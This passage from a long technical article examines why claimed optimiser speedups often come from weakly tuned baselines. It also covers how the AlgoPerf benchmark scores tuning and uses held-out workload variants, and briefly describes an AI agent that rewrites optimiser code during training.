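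Instead of RAdam, they proposed increasing the learning rate linearly over the first $2/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, or 2,000 steps at the default $\beta_2$. This rule has nothing to tune, although Dahl and colleagues describe it as tuned warmup. They compared it with RAdam on ResNet-50 for nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta_2$. In eight, the error rates were within 0.4 percentage points of each other, and in the ninth the simple warmup was 1.1 points better. The developers of Ranger, an optimiser built on RAdam, later switched to the simple rule, and *Ranger21* (2021) reports that it behaved similarly.

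The formula shows that RAdam is Adam with a warmup schedule that has no settings to choose. Such a schedule is useful, but Adam users can have one without a new optimiser. RAdam looked like a better update rule mainly in comparisons where the baseline had no warmup.

### LARS, LAMB and large batches

With enough processors, a computer can process a much larger batch per step in about the same time. If the number of steps falls in proportion, training finishes sooner. But the hyperparameters need retuning for each batch size, and beyond some size the number of steps falls less than proportionally. Two optimisers were meant to raise that limit. LARS (2017) is momentum with the update normalised separately for each layer of the network, and LAMB (2019) modifies Adam in a similar way. LAMB's inventors claimed that Adam could not match it beyond a batch size of 16,384 when training BERT, a language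 model from Google.

LARS became the standard choice for ResNet-50 in MLPerf Training, where entrants used it to set speed records. Those records could not show that LARS was necessary. The competition compared hardware and systems, so its rules allowed only LARS and momentum SGD, and entrants had little reason to work on momentum SGD.

Nado, Shallue and colleagues tested both claims in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021). They trained ResNet-50 with a batch size of 32,768 and a limit of 2,512 steps, using the MLPerf target of 75.9% accuracy, and tuned Nesterov momentum from scratch. Across 50 runs with each optimiser, Nesterov and LARS had the same median accuracy, 75.97%. Nesterov reached the target in 34 runs and LARS in 35.

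Matching LARS took a good deal of work. The published LARS program contained several details unrelated to LARS. For instance, it left certain parameters unregularised, and this turned out to be extremely important for both optimisers. A baseline without these details would have looked slower, and many readers would have credited the difference to LARS. The shape of the warmup also mattered. The table shows the median accuracy over 50 runs when Nado and colleagues changed only that shape, using a second, simplified Nesterov configuration.

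| Warmup shape | Nesterov | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Quadratic (slower at first) | 75.92% | 75.69% |

Each optimiser reaches the target with its own warmup but not with the other's, so a researcher who used the same schedule for both would have decided the winner by choosing the schedule.

The BERT result had a simpler explanation. The Adam baseline came from BERT's public code, which left out Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero and had a sudden jump in its learning-rate schedule. More than 3,000 copies of the training code on GitHub contained the same jump. Nado and colleagues fixed both problems and tuned Adam. With training at batch size 32,768, Adam then scored 91.58 on a question-answering test, compared with 91.48 for LAMB. With a mixture of larger batches, Adam scored 91.04 and LAMB 90.58.

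These numbers refute the claim that Adam cannot keep up at such batch sizes. They are weaker evidence that Adam is better than LAMB, because Nado and colleagues compared their newly tuned Adam with LAMB's published scores, and LAMB might also have improved with more tuning. On ResNet-50, they declined to name a winner.

They also found that tuning matters more when training has to finish in fewer steps. With 6,000 steps instead of 2,512 and a plain cosine schedule, Nesterov reached 76.7%, LARS 76.9% and Adam up to 76.4%, all above the target with little tuning. Benchmarks of training speed therefore compare optimisers under the conditions where small differences in tuning have the largest effect.

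### The GPT-3 recipe

Much the same thing has happened with language models. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, list ten recent optimisers and the speedups over AdamW that their inventors claimed:

- 1.4 times for SOAP
- 2 times for Sophia, Muon, MARS, Cautious AdamW, Block-wise Learning Rate Adam, FOCUS, SWAN and SPlus
- 3 times for DION

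Many papers on new optimisers take the settings for their AdamW baseline from the recipe OpenAI published in 2020 with its language model GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues used this recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. They report that the papers introducing five of the ten optimisers on the list (Sophia, MARS, Cautious AdamW, Block-wise Learning Rate Adam and FOCUS) used this recipe. All five papers claimed a twofold speedup.

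If a new method is $S$ times as fast as the published baseline, and better tuning would make the baseline $b$ times as fast, the real speedup is $S/b$. With $S = 2$ and $b = 2$, the new method is no faster than the tuned baseline. With $b = 1.5$, it is still a third faster. The result for the recipe shows that a twofold speedup over this baseline is no evidence of a better update rule. It does not show that all five claimed speedups would disappear with better tuning, because $b$ will differ from one paper to another and the calculation assumes that further tuning would not help the new method.

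Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives much more thoroughly. For six combinations of model size and amount of data, they adjusted one hyperparameter at a time and cycled through them until no change helped. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage was smaller in larger models. Some of the new optimisers seem to be faster, but by much less than their inventors claimed.

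They also found that copying settings from one optimiser to another is unfair even when the two are closely related. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, although both treat each parameter separately. Many earlier comparisons had tried to be fair by using the same weight decay and learning rate for every optimiser.

Careful testers can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues published a similar comparison in 2025 and found that AdEMAMix and MARS beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than MARS. Wen and colleagues think batch size is probably the main reason. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of 20,000 or 100,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), where gradients are noisy and averaging them helps most. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. In the larger experiments, Wen and colleagues also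 settled on higher learning rates, 0.004 to 0.008 compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for Semenov and colleagues. This is only one side's account, and Wen and colleagues call their investigation preliminary. But neither team was promoting its own optimiser in these comparisons, so bias towards a favourite method is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

### Why weak baselines persist

The inventors of an optimiser can overstate its speed without being dishonest. They choose the baseline, and they have usually spent months learning how to make their own method work. They may pick a schedule that suits it without checking whether it also suits AdamW. They may choose tasks on which overfitting is a serious problem and regularise the baseline too little. Dahl and colleagues observe that the least careful experiments take the least effort and also tend to give the most impressive results.

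Nado and colleagues criticise the research community for valuing new methods too highly and strong baselines too little. Finding that an old optimiser matches a new one takes as much computing as inventing a new method, but usually earns less attention.

George Dahl and Zachary Nado, who co-wrote the replies to Wilson and colleagues and to the LARS and LAMB papers and also led the work on AlgoPerf, are not neutral either. They have long held that tuning explains many claimed improvements. Ma and Yarats, and the team behind the GPT-3 recipe result, reached similar conclusions independently, which makes the pattern more convincing.

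Requiring every paper to report how many trials each method received would help, but it would miss the tuning done before anyone starts counting, which is much of the total. Choi and colleagues admit that they could not easily quantify the effort behind their search spaces, because their first guesses drew on years of experience with the same models. AdamW also benefits from uncounted tuning, because thousands of users have worked out which hyperparameter values tend to suit it.

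Developing a new method can hide even more tuning. Suppose a team tries 1,000 variants of AdamW, none better than the original, and measures the speed of each with a random error of about 3%. The luckiest variant will typically look almost 10% faster. The team can then truthfully report that it did not tune this variant, although choosing it out of 1,000 was a form of tuning. Claims that an optimiser "needs no tuning" are hard to assess for the same reason. As Nado and colleagues point out, testing such a claim requires problems that the inventors did not use while developing the method. In 2023, Dahl and colleagues knew of no popular training algorithm for which anyone had precisely defined and convincingly demonstrated this property.

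AlgoPerf's designers do not think hidden tuning matters if the result also works on new tasks. The lucky variant in the example would lose its 10% advantage on other tasks, while a real improvement would keep most of its advantage. AlgoPerf therefore makes the search space or tuning procedure part of the entry, limits the tuning an entrant can do for each workload, and runs the same algorithm on all workloads. It does not try to reconstruct how much work went into an entry.

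## How AlgoPerf charges an algorithm for its tuning

AlgoPerf has two rulesets, with a separate competition under each. External tuning imitates a practitioner who has several machines and tries a different setting on each. Self-tuning imitates one who has a single machine, so every hour spent trying settings delays the result. A valid self-tuning entry would also be valid under external tuning, but not the other way round.

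### Several tries at once

An external-tuning entrant submits a search space along with the code, and the same search space has to serve every workload. In the 2023 design by Dahl and colleagues, the organisers then do the following for each workload:

1. They draw 20 settings from the search space by quasirandom sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly than independent random draws would.
2. They train once with each setting and record how long each run takes to reach the target.
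3. They keep the fastest time.
4. They repeat the whole study five times and take the median of the five results.

The five studies represent five practitioners tuning the algorithm independently, so the median is roughly what a typical user could expect. With 20 trials per study, this takes 100 runs per workload. For the first competition, the organisers cut the trials to five per study, or 25 runs per workload.

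Suppose three of the five trials in a study reach the target, in 6, 8 and 9 hours, and the other two never do. The study's result is 6 hours. A user running the trials in parallel would have kept five machines busy for those 6 hours, but the score counts only one of them. External tuning therefore penalizes the need for tuning by limiting the number of trials. An algorithm that usually finds a good setting within five trials does well, while one that needs 50 usually fails.

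Entrants may submit a fixed list of settings instead of ranges. If the list has five settings and each study runs five trials, every study tries the whole list, and the studies differ only in their random seeds. The winning Distributed Shampoo entry used such a list.

With a list of 20 settings, an entrant could include the best one for each of the eight workloads and so tune to each individually. Dahl and colleagues allowed this because such a list might also work on new tasks, and they added altered versions of the workloads to detect lists that did not. The limit is now five settings, too few to include a separate one for every workload. Kasimbeg and colleagues say the organisers shortened the list mainly to save computing time, but that this also lowered the risk of entries fitting the benchmark's own workloads too closely.

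### One machine, with the clock running

A self-tuning entry has no hyperparameters for the user to set, and each study is a single run. The algorithm may use the same values on every workload or search for better ones during training, for instance by testing several step lengths before each update. Any such search counts as training time. To compensate, the 2023 design and the first competition gave self-tuning entries three times the time limit for external tuning.

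The NAdamW Sequential entry shows how much time searching on the clock can add. It ran three settings one after another, each for about a third of the allowed time, or about one external time limit. On translation, it reached the target after 2.36 external limits. If the first two settings used up their full shares, the third needed only about 0.36, less than half the 0.84 that the self-tuning baseline took with its single setting. Under external tuning, the three settings would have run in parallel and the result would have been about 0.36 instead of 2.36, which is almost three times the baseline's time. NAdamW Sequential was slower than the baseline on all six workloads where it reached the target.

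Picking one good setting beforehand and using it everywhere is safer, and all 13 entrants in the 2026 round did so. In practice, then, self-tuning mostly tests how good an algorithm's defaults are. Entrants may use any amount of computing to find their setting. Dahl and colleagues reason that a setting that has to work on all the workloads might work on others too. The rules forbid code that recognises a particular workload, for example from the shapes of its parameter arrays, and then loads values found for it in advance. The one exception is the batch size, which entrants may choose for each workload because algorithms differ in how much memory they need.

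The triple time limit for self-tuning entries was wasteful. Whenever the self-tuning winner of the first competition reached a target, it did so within the external limit, but runs that never reached the target could continue for three times as long. Counting the altered workloads, a self-tuning entry needed 70 runs and about 1,850 hours on the official server, or 26 hours per run. An external entry needed 350 runs and about 3,470 hours, or 10 hours per run. Kasimbeg and colleagues suggested giving both rulesets the same limit. Version 1 of the benchmark set the self-tuning limit at 1.5 times the external one.

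### What five tries bought

Two algorithms, Schedule-Free AdamW and the NAdamW baseline, took part under both rulesets of the first competition. The table gives their times as fractions of the external time limit, except on ResNet-50, where none of the four entries reached the target reliably.

| Workload | Schedule-Free AdamW, self-tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW, external | NAdamW, self-tuning | NAdamW, external |
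|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| MRI reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Conformer (speech) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DeepSpeech (speech) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Molecular properties | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Translation | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Schedule-Free AdamW took 5% to 16% less time on six workloads, and 65% less on translation, when it had five settings to choose from. This is only a rough measure of how much the extra tries help, because the algorithm's inventors prepared the two entries separately.

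Kasimbeg and colleagues also report that the self-tuning version, which won its own ruleset, would have scored 0.4804 and come eighth under external tuning. Across the seven workloads in the table, it was about 10% faster than the external baseline, while Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster than the self-tuning version. They find it encouraging that an algorithm running on one machine beat a baseline that had five.

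The last two columns of the table make that result less impressive. The NAdamW baseline gained almost nothing from its extra tries. On average, the external version was about 2% slower than the self-tuning one, mainly because of click prediction, so beating it was no harder. The organisers had already chosen a good single setting for the self-tuning baseline, and that setting did as well as five timed tries. The comparison is better evidence that well-chosen defaults work than that Schedule-Free AdamW can replace tuning.

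The self-tuned entry was 10% faster than the external baseline but ranked below it (the baseline came sixth) because of a rule that has little to do with tuning. AlgoPerf voids an entry's time on a workload if the entry takes more than four times as long as the fastest entry on an altered version of that workload. The self-tuned entry lost its credit for click prediction this way. With that credit restored, the published times give it a score of about 0.60, slightly above the baseline's 0.57.

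### Which hyperparameters make sharing costly

By the measure $\Phi(H)$ from the previous section, each of the four optimisers loses at least 16.9% on its worst workload when it uses one setting for all of them, but the losses vary widely across workloads. In the 2023 experiments by Dahl and colleagues, AdamW's shared setting lost less than half a per cent on click prediction and MRI reconstruction, about 16% on both image classifiers, and 17% and 20% on the two speech recognisers. NAdamW's lost less on DeepSpeech (7%) and on predicting molecular properties (2%), but it lost 10% on click prediction. As the relaxed targets showed, a run on that workload gets within 10% almost immediately. $\Phi(H)$ gives equal percentage losses equal weight on every workload, so the setting it favours can leave one workload barely trained.

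For the 2026 round, Kasimbeg and colleagues looked for the hyperparameters responsible. They tried 100 settings of each of four optimisers on all nine workloads:

- NAdamW
- Muon, which treats the update for each layer as a matrix
- AdEMAMix
- single-worker DiLoCo, which takes 50 to 150 ordinary AdamW steps and then applies momentum to the overall change they produced

For each hyperparameter $\theta$, they compared the values in the best 10% of runs with the values in all the runs. If the best runs have much the same values as the rest, the hyperparameter hardly matters. Their importance index is

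$$\mathcal{I}(\theta)=\frac{W_1\big(P_{\text{top}}(\theta),\,P_{\text{all}}(\theta)\big)}{\theta_{\max}-\theta_{\min}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{top}}$ and $P_{\text{all}}$ are the two distributions of values, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the smallest average distance the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Dividing by the width of the search range makes hyperparameters comparable. For hyperparameters sampled on a logarithmic scale, such as the learning rate, both the distance and the width are calculated using logarithms.

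Suppose the tested values are spread evenly over the range. The index is 0.5 if all the best runs share one value at the edge of the range. It is 0.25 if they share one value in the middle, but also if they are spread evenly over the upper half. The same score can therefore come from a hyperparameter that needs a precise value or from one whose search range was off-centre. Even a hyperparameter with no effect would typically score about 0.1, because ten runs never spread perfectly evenly. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the search space, and they chose ranges that contain good values for every workload.

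For every optimiser, the learning rate was consistently among the two most important hyperparameters across workloads. Most of the optimisers were also sensitive to momentum ($\beta_1$, or its equivalent in Muon). The learning rate was also hard to set, because no single value suited every task. With NAdamW, the ranges of learning rates in the best 5% of runs barely overlapped between Conformer and DeepSpeech, although both are speech recognisers trained on the same recordings. With AdEMAMix, the best range for MRI reconstruction barely overlapped with the ranges for three other workloads and did not overlap with those for two more.

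Each of these ranges comes from only five runs, in which all the other hyperparameters varied too, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. But the 2023 target-setting runs show a similar pattern. The best of 200 NAdamW settings had a learning rate of 0.0013 on Conformer and 0.0050 on DeepSpeech. The best $\beta_2$ on DeepSpeech was 0.63, far from the usual 0.999.

### How much speed survives without retuning

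Disjoint ranges do not reveal how much time a compromise costs. To measure this, Kasimbeg and colleagues gave each setting $c$ a speed score on each workload $w$,

$$S_w(c)=\frac{T_w}{t_w(c)},$$

where $T_w$ is the basic time limit and $t_w(c)$ is the time to the target. A run that takes exactly the limit scores 1, and one that takes half the limit scores 2. They then compared the best single setting with the best choice for each workload separately:

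$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\max_c \frac{1}{9}\sum_w S_w(c)}{\frac{1}{9}\sum_w \max_c S_w(c)}.$$

They call this ratio retention. It is $0.989/1.509 = 65.5\%$ for NAdamW and $0.927/1.973 = 47.0\%$ for Muon. The table gives the results for all four optimisers, with the share of settings that averaged 0.20 or less and the width of the learning-rate range.

| Optimiser | Best shared setting | Best setting per workload | Retention | Settings averaging 0.20 or less | Highest ÷ lowest learning rate tried |
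|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% | 70% | 500 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% | 1% | 3.3 |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% | 71% | 1,000 |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% | 85% | 10,000 |

Muon's average is 31% higher than NAdamW's when each workload has its own setting, but 6% lower when all workloads share one. People who tune Muon for every task and people who use it with fixed values could therefore both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about whether it is faster.

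This reversal is more reliable than the exact numbers. Very fast runs have a large effect on an average of speed scores. In the official 2026 round, for example, Muon reached the molecular target in about a sixth of the basic limit. Such a run scores about 6, which alone adds two thirds of a point to a nine-workload average. Choosing the best of 100 runs separately on each workload also benefits more from luck than choosing one setting for all nine, so every retention figure is probably somewhat too low.

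Some of the times are also projections. When a run missed its target, Kasimbeg and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $y_\infty \pm A\,t^{-\gamma}$ to its best results so far and used it to estimate when the run would have reached the target. If the projected time was within twice the limit, the run scored between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise it scored zero. This is more lenient than the official all-or-nothing rule, and it keeps near misses from distorting the comparison. But the learning rate had fallen to zero by the end of these runs, so they could not have continued along the fitted curve, and the projected time is a guess about a longer run with a different schedule.

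AdEMAMix shows how much results can differ from those under the official rule. Its best shared setting averaged 0.583 here, but the official entry that Kasimbeg and colleagues based on it reached only three of nine targets. The entry's setting suited most tasks badly but worked very well on language modelling, where it reached the target in 27% of its time limit, against 38% for the entry that was in effect AdamW.

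DiLoCo looks by far the easiest to tune, partly because someone had evidently done much of the tuning before the experiment began. Its learning rates varied by a factor of about three, against 500 for NAdamW, and the ranges for its other numerical settings were narrow too. This is the same problem as with the narrow and broad AdamW search spaces. Only one of DiLoCo's 100 settings averaged 0.20 or less, and with up to five trials it had the highest expected score of the four algorithms. NAdamW and Muon overtook it only with more trials. Narrow ranges can also give a slow algorithm high retention, and DiLoCo came last in the official round. A search space with only one setting would have a retention of 100%, however slow that setting was.

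The optimisers also differ in how many hyperparameters they have, and 100 trials cover a three-dimensional space far better than a nine-dimensional one. Kasimbeg and colleagues accept that this confounds the comparison but consider it unavoidable, because users with a limited budget face the same difficulty. Their hyperparameter counts are inconsistent. NAdamW has three in the table of results but seven in the list of search spaces, DiLoCo has four and five, Muon has five and nine, and AdEMAMix has seven in both. The larger counts include minor choices such as the length of warmup. By the smaller counts, NAdamW has the fewest hyperparameters, which could explain much of its high retention, but by the larger counts it has as many as AdEMAMix.

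### An agent that tunes during the run

The rulesets assume that tuning takes time on the training machine. In *Reactive Optimizers*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2026) moved much of that work off the machine. Their system, OPAL, uses an AI agent to monitor a single training run and rewrite the optimiser's source code during the run. The agent can change the update rule for one group of parameters, respond to a sudden jump in the loss, or invent a new schedule. In the main experiments, it used the language model Claude Opus 5.5. OPAL learns nothing from earlier runs and is meant for people who can make only one serious attempt at a new task.

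One test used a small Amharic language model with a standard recipe that nobody had tuned for Amharic. The test measured how many bits were needed to encode a sentence the model had not seen (lower is better).

| Method | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 83.48 |
| OPAL, starting from the standard recipe | 81.11 |
| Standard recipe after a learning-rate sweep | 80.89 |
| OPAL, starting from the swept recipe | 80.73 |

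In one run, the agent achieved about nine tenths of the sweep's improvement. Adding the agent after the sweep helped only slightly, so on this task it was mostly a substitute for ordinary learning-rate tuning. OPAL also beat the official recipes for two image generators, where researchers seldom tune the optimiser. In most of these tests, Bai and colleagues compared quality after a fixed amount of training, so those results are not speedups in AlgoPerf's sense.

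Bai and colleagues describe the method as using language-model tokens in place of GPU time and researchers' time. AlgoPerf's clock would count any time that training spent waiting for the agent. If the agent worked in parallel on remote computers, the clock would count almost nothing, even though the agent might use a great deal of computing. External tuning also leaves most of its computing out of the score, but it fixes the number of trials, so the amount left out is roughly known. For an agent, the simplest equivalent would be a common budget in money, covering tokens and machine time. The natural comparison for OPAL would then be a learning-rate sweep that costs the same, though the result could change with the price of tokens.

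Charging for an agent's tuning in money would still leave open what prior information the agent may use. AlgoPerf bans code that recognises ResNet-50 and loads settings found for it beforehand. A language model was probably trained on many published recipes for ResNet-50 and could reproduce one without such code. The rules allow training algorithms produced by machine learning if entrants disclose the data used to develop them, but an entrant who rents a commercial model cannot disclose that model's training data. Testing agents on tasks that appeared after the model's training data was collected would be a better safeguard, although the organisers would need new tasks for each generation of models.

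## Why rankings change from one training task to another

The result of a fair, well-tuned comparison on one task may not hold on another. As expected, different optimisers can work best for a speech recogniser and an image classifier. Dahl and colleagues showed that the ranking can also reverse when the task stays the same and only a small detail of the network changes.

### Small changes to a network

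A Wide ResNet is an image classifier made of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The stride is how far a filter moves at each step, so a larger stride produces a smaller output. Dahl and colleagues trained the standard network on CIFAR-10 with Nesterov momentum and AdamW, trying a range of learning rates for each. They then changed the stride in the last group of layers from two to one and repeated the experiment. The table gives the test error at the best learning rate.

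| Method | Standard network | Altered stride |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov with warmup | 3.80% | 3.78% |

Nesterov won on the standard network, but the change almost doubled its error and hardly affected AdamW's.

The cause is the curvature of the loss at the start of training. With the smaller stride, the last group no longer shrinks the image, so the final layer receives 51,840 numbers instead of 640. The usual random starting values keep that layer's outputs at a reasonable size for any number of inputs, but not its gradients or the curvature. The largest curvature in any direction rose from 32 to 1,052. By the $2/L$ rule from the first section, this lowers the largest safe learning rate for plain gradient descent from about 0.06 to 0.002. Momentum changes both limits but not their ratio.

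In one run with a learning rate of 0.215, the training loss became unstable and recovered within the first ten steps, but the network still ended up worse. A warmup of 1,000 steps kept the early updates small and removed the problem. AdamW's first updates do not grow with the gradients, which is probably why it did not need warmup.

Batch normalisation can cause the same trouble. It rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread within each batch. Dahl and colleagues added an extra normalisation layer after every block of a 200-layer ResNet. On the standard network, Nesterov had an error of 20.9% and AdamW 26.3%. With the extra layers, AdamW's error rose to 27.2%, while Nesterov failed at every learning rate they tried. The initial curvature was above ten billion, and warmup alone did not fix the problem. Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a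 set limit, brought Nesterov's error back to 20.9%.

The same extra layers had slightly helped Nesterov on a 50-layer network, so a test on the smaller model would not have revealed the failure. The failure also depended on the starting values of the normalisation layers. AlgoPerf's ResNet-50 sets some of these values to zero to make training more stable, and the team had to undo this to produce the instability.

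The rankings in these two experiments depended as much on the training recipe as on the optimiser. Nesterov with warmup beat AdamW on both versions of the Wide ResNet, and Nesterov with clipping beat it on both versions of ResNet-200. The ranking reversed only when Nesterov lacked these safeguards.

The remaining experiment used the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on a translation task. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input. The original design, called Post-LN, normalises the sum. A later one, Pre-LN, normalises the block's input instead. Dahl and colleagues gave each optimiser its own search space and ran 100 trials on each design. They also resampled these trials to estimate the average result a user would get from only 20. The table gives BLEU scores, where higher is better.

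| Optimiser | Pre-LN, best of 100 | Post-LN, best of 100 | Pre-LN, 20 trials | Post-LN, 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 31.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 29.6 |
| AdamW | 31.3 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 29.7 |
| Shampoo | 30.2 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Nesterov | 29.3 | 26.3 | 28.9 | 20.0 |

Here the best results stay in the same order, but the gaps between them change. Moving the normalisation worsens Shampoo's best result by 0.3 points, AdamW's and NAdamW's by about 0.5, and Nesterov's by 3.0. The change also makes good settings harder to find. With 20 trials on Post-LN, Nesterov's result has a standard deviation of 7 points, so two careful testers could report very different gaps between it and AdamW.

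A comparison with a published result therefore has to match details of this size. Otherwise the difference may have nothing to do with the training algorithms.

### AlgoPerf's workloads

AlgoPerf fixes the network in each workload so that nobody can change such details. It uses several workloads so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single network. The table lists the workloads with some results from the 2023 target-setting runs. Each figure is the best result from either of the two optimisers named, with 200 settings tried for each.

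| Task | Data | Model | Measure | AdamW or NAdamW | Heavy Ball or Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | Criteo 1TB | DLRM (small) | Loss (lower is better) | 0.1236 | 0.1259 |
| MRI reconstruction | fastMRI | U-Net | Similarity to the full scan (higher) | 0.7345 | 0.7346 |
| Image classification | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Error (lower) | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Image classification | ImageNet | Vision Transformer | Error (lower) | 22.5% | 24.3% |
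| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | Conformer | Words wrong (lower) | 7.8% | 13.1% |
| Speech recognition | LibriSpeech | DeepSpeech | Words wrong (lower) | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| Molecular properties | OGBG | Graph network | Mean average precision (higher) | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| Translation | WMT | Transformer | BLEU (higher) | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| Language modelling (added in version 1) | FineWeb-Edu 10B | Decoder-only transformer | Perplexity (lower) | – | – |

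The momentum methods are slightly ahead on ResNet-50 but almost two points behind on the Vision Transformer. Both networks classify the same photographs, but the organisers distort the training images more heavily for the Vision Transformer, so the network is not the only difference. On speech recognition, momentum is not competitive. On MRI reconstruction and molecular properties, the gap is smaller than the variation between repeats of the winning run, so those results do not establish a ranking.

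Optimisers that do badly overall can still be the fastest on a workload. LAMB reached only two of the eight targets in the 2023 baseline experiments, but it was the fastest baseline on translation. In the first competition, five entries were each the fastest on at least one of the eight workloads.

With this much variation, the choice of workloads could easily decide the winner. Kasimbeg and colleagues checked this by rescoring the first competition with each workload left out in turn. Distributed Shampoo stayed first in seven of the eight cases, but Schedule-Free AdamW overtook it, by 0.81 to 0.77, when the molecular task was left out. The order of the self-tuning entries never changed. The organisers had once planned a qualifying round that needed less compute, with only three workloads (click prediction, molecular properties and translation). Scoring on those three gave a substantially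 different ranking from the full set. At least among these entries, identifying the leaders seems to take more than three workloads, and eight seem to be enough.

Rescoring the entries cannot show how they would do on kinds of task that the benchmark lacks. Dahl and colleagues listed weather prediction, video understanding, image generation, language modelling and detecting objects in 3D scans as missing. They left out reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, because it might need different methods and a different kind of test. Version 1 filled the most obvious gap by adding a language model that predicts the next token of educational web pages. Its target is a perplexity of 22.3, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely tokens.

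Dahl and colleagues also worry that popular tasks favour existing optimisers, because researchers keep the networks that train well with the methods they already use. We would therefore expect Adam to work well on architectures developed with it. A new optimiser might be much better on networks that researchers abandoned because Adam could not train them. A benchmark made of popular tasks cannot detect this, however many tasks it includes.

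### Altered workloads as a check on overfitting

Entrants know the main workloads in advance and can fit their algorithms to them. The 2023 design therefore included altered versions, called held-out workloads. The organisers published three variants of each workload, 24 in all, and would draw one per workload at random only after the entries were final. An entry that did too badly on the variant would lose its credit for the original.

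Dahl and colleagues wanted changes that a practitioner might make, such as a different activation function (the formula applied to each number between layers) or another type of normalisation. One translation variant sharpens the network's attention, the mechanism that weighs words against each other, to imitate instabilities in larger transformers. Some changes improved the network. For example, removing the shortcut connections from DeepSpeech lowered its share of wrong words from 11.4% to 10.5%.

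A useful variant also had to need different hyperparameters from the original. To test this, they took the 200 NAdamW settings already tried on the original workload $w$ and ran them all on the variant $w'$. Let $h^*(w)$ be the best setting on $w$, and let $\text{rank}(h, w)$ be the number of settings that beat $h$ on $w$. They looked for variants with a large value of

$$\min\{\text{rank}(h^*(w), w'),\ \text{rank}(h^*(w'), w)\}.$$

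The value is zero if one setting is best on both workloads. It is large only if each workload's best setting does poorly on the other. For the Post-LN version of the translation model, the two ranks were 76 and 23, so the value was 23. The original model's best setting got a BLEU score of 11.2 on this variant, while the variant's own best setting got 30.2. The original's best setting scored zero on the other two translation variants.

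The organisers had no fixed threshold for the rank and used their judgement. They also wanted NAdamW's result on the variant to be within about 10% of its original result, to rule out changes that ruined the network.

A setting's rank does not show how much worse its result is than the best one. The best setting for the original MRI network ranked 26 on a variant with different normalisation, but its result there was only 0.2% below the best. On a DeepSpeech variant, the setting ranked 32 gave a word error rate of 17.8%, compared with 13.1% for the best setting. The test used only NAdamW, and a variant that is hard for one algorithm may not be hard for another.

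Good variants were hard to find. In an early attempt, Dahl and colleagues drew 60 random versions of the molecular network, but only 16 trained well enough, and almost none of those differed enough from the original. The team tried noisier labels, stronger image distortion and rescaled shortcut connections. These often affected the network's performance but seldom changed NAdamW's best learning rate. At least four of the 24 variants they accepted had the same best setting, out of the 200, as the original. Where the rank test failed, they settled for variants whose best learning rate differed from the original's in a separate sweep.

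They suggest that this robustness may help explain the success of Adam-like methods, since trivial changes to a network can greatly change the best learning rate for momentum. This seems plausible, because a practitioner who keeps adjusting a network would rather not retune each time, even if momentum could do slightly better with perfect settings. But the robustness does not always extend from one network to another. NAdamW's learning rates for the two speech recognisers, for example, barely overlapped.

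### What the variants did in the competition

To save computing time, the organisers drew only one variant per dataset for the first competition, six in total. Under external tuning, entries lost seven of their times on the main workloads because of their results on the variants. In six of these cases, the entry reached the variant's target but took more than four times as long as the fastest entry. Five of the six were on the molecular task, where a matrix-based entry called CASPR Adaptive was exceptionally fast. In the seventh case, the program stopped with an error. No entry lost a time because it ran out of time on a variant.

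Without the variants, Amos and CASPR Adaptive swap seventh and eighth place in the external-tuning ranking, and the other places stay the same. Five molecular times would count again, but each is more than twice the fastest time, so they add little to any algorithm's score.

Kasimbeg and colleagues reasonably describe the top entries as surprisingly robust to changes in the workload, but the test was not very demanding. They acknowledge that the variants' targets were not especially strict. On click prediction, the externally tuned entries that finished needed 65% to 94% of the time limit for the original and only 3% to 14% for the variant. Some variants, including the ResNet-50 one, also had the same best NAdamW setting as the original.

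The variants also accounted for 150 of the 350 training runs that each externally tuned entry needed, and the organisers had to design, program and test every variant. Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed replacing them with one or two complete workloads, which they expected to bring similar benefits with less computation and development work.

The main argument for keeping the variants is that they may have deterred entrants, who knew about them when preparing their entries, from fitting their settings too closely to the main workloads. Rescoring the same entries without the variants cannot show what people would have submitted if there had been none. Kasimbeg and colleagues raise this point but still think the variants' drawbacks probably outweigh their benefits.

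The proposal to replace the variants with a new workload is reasonable, mainly because the tuning rules changed. The variants were partly meant to discourage entrants from fitting a list of 20 settings to the known workloads, and entrants may now list only five. A new workload also tests an algorithm on a different kind of problem, while many of the variants repeated the same few changes. But entrants can fit their settings to the new workload too once they know it, so it does not fully replace a test drawn after the entries are final.

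In version 1, the scores for the 2026 round come from the nine main workloads. Kasimbeg and colleagues mention no penalty for failing on a variant in their description of the scoring.

### Results from other fields
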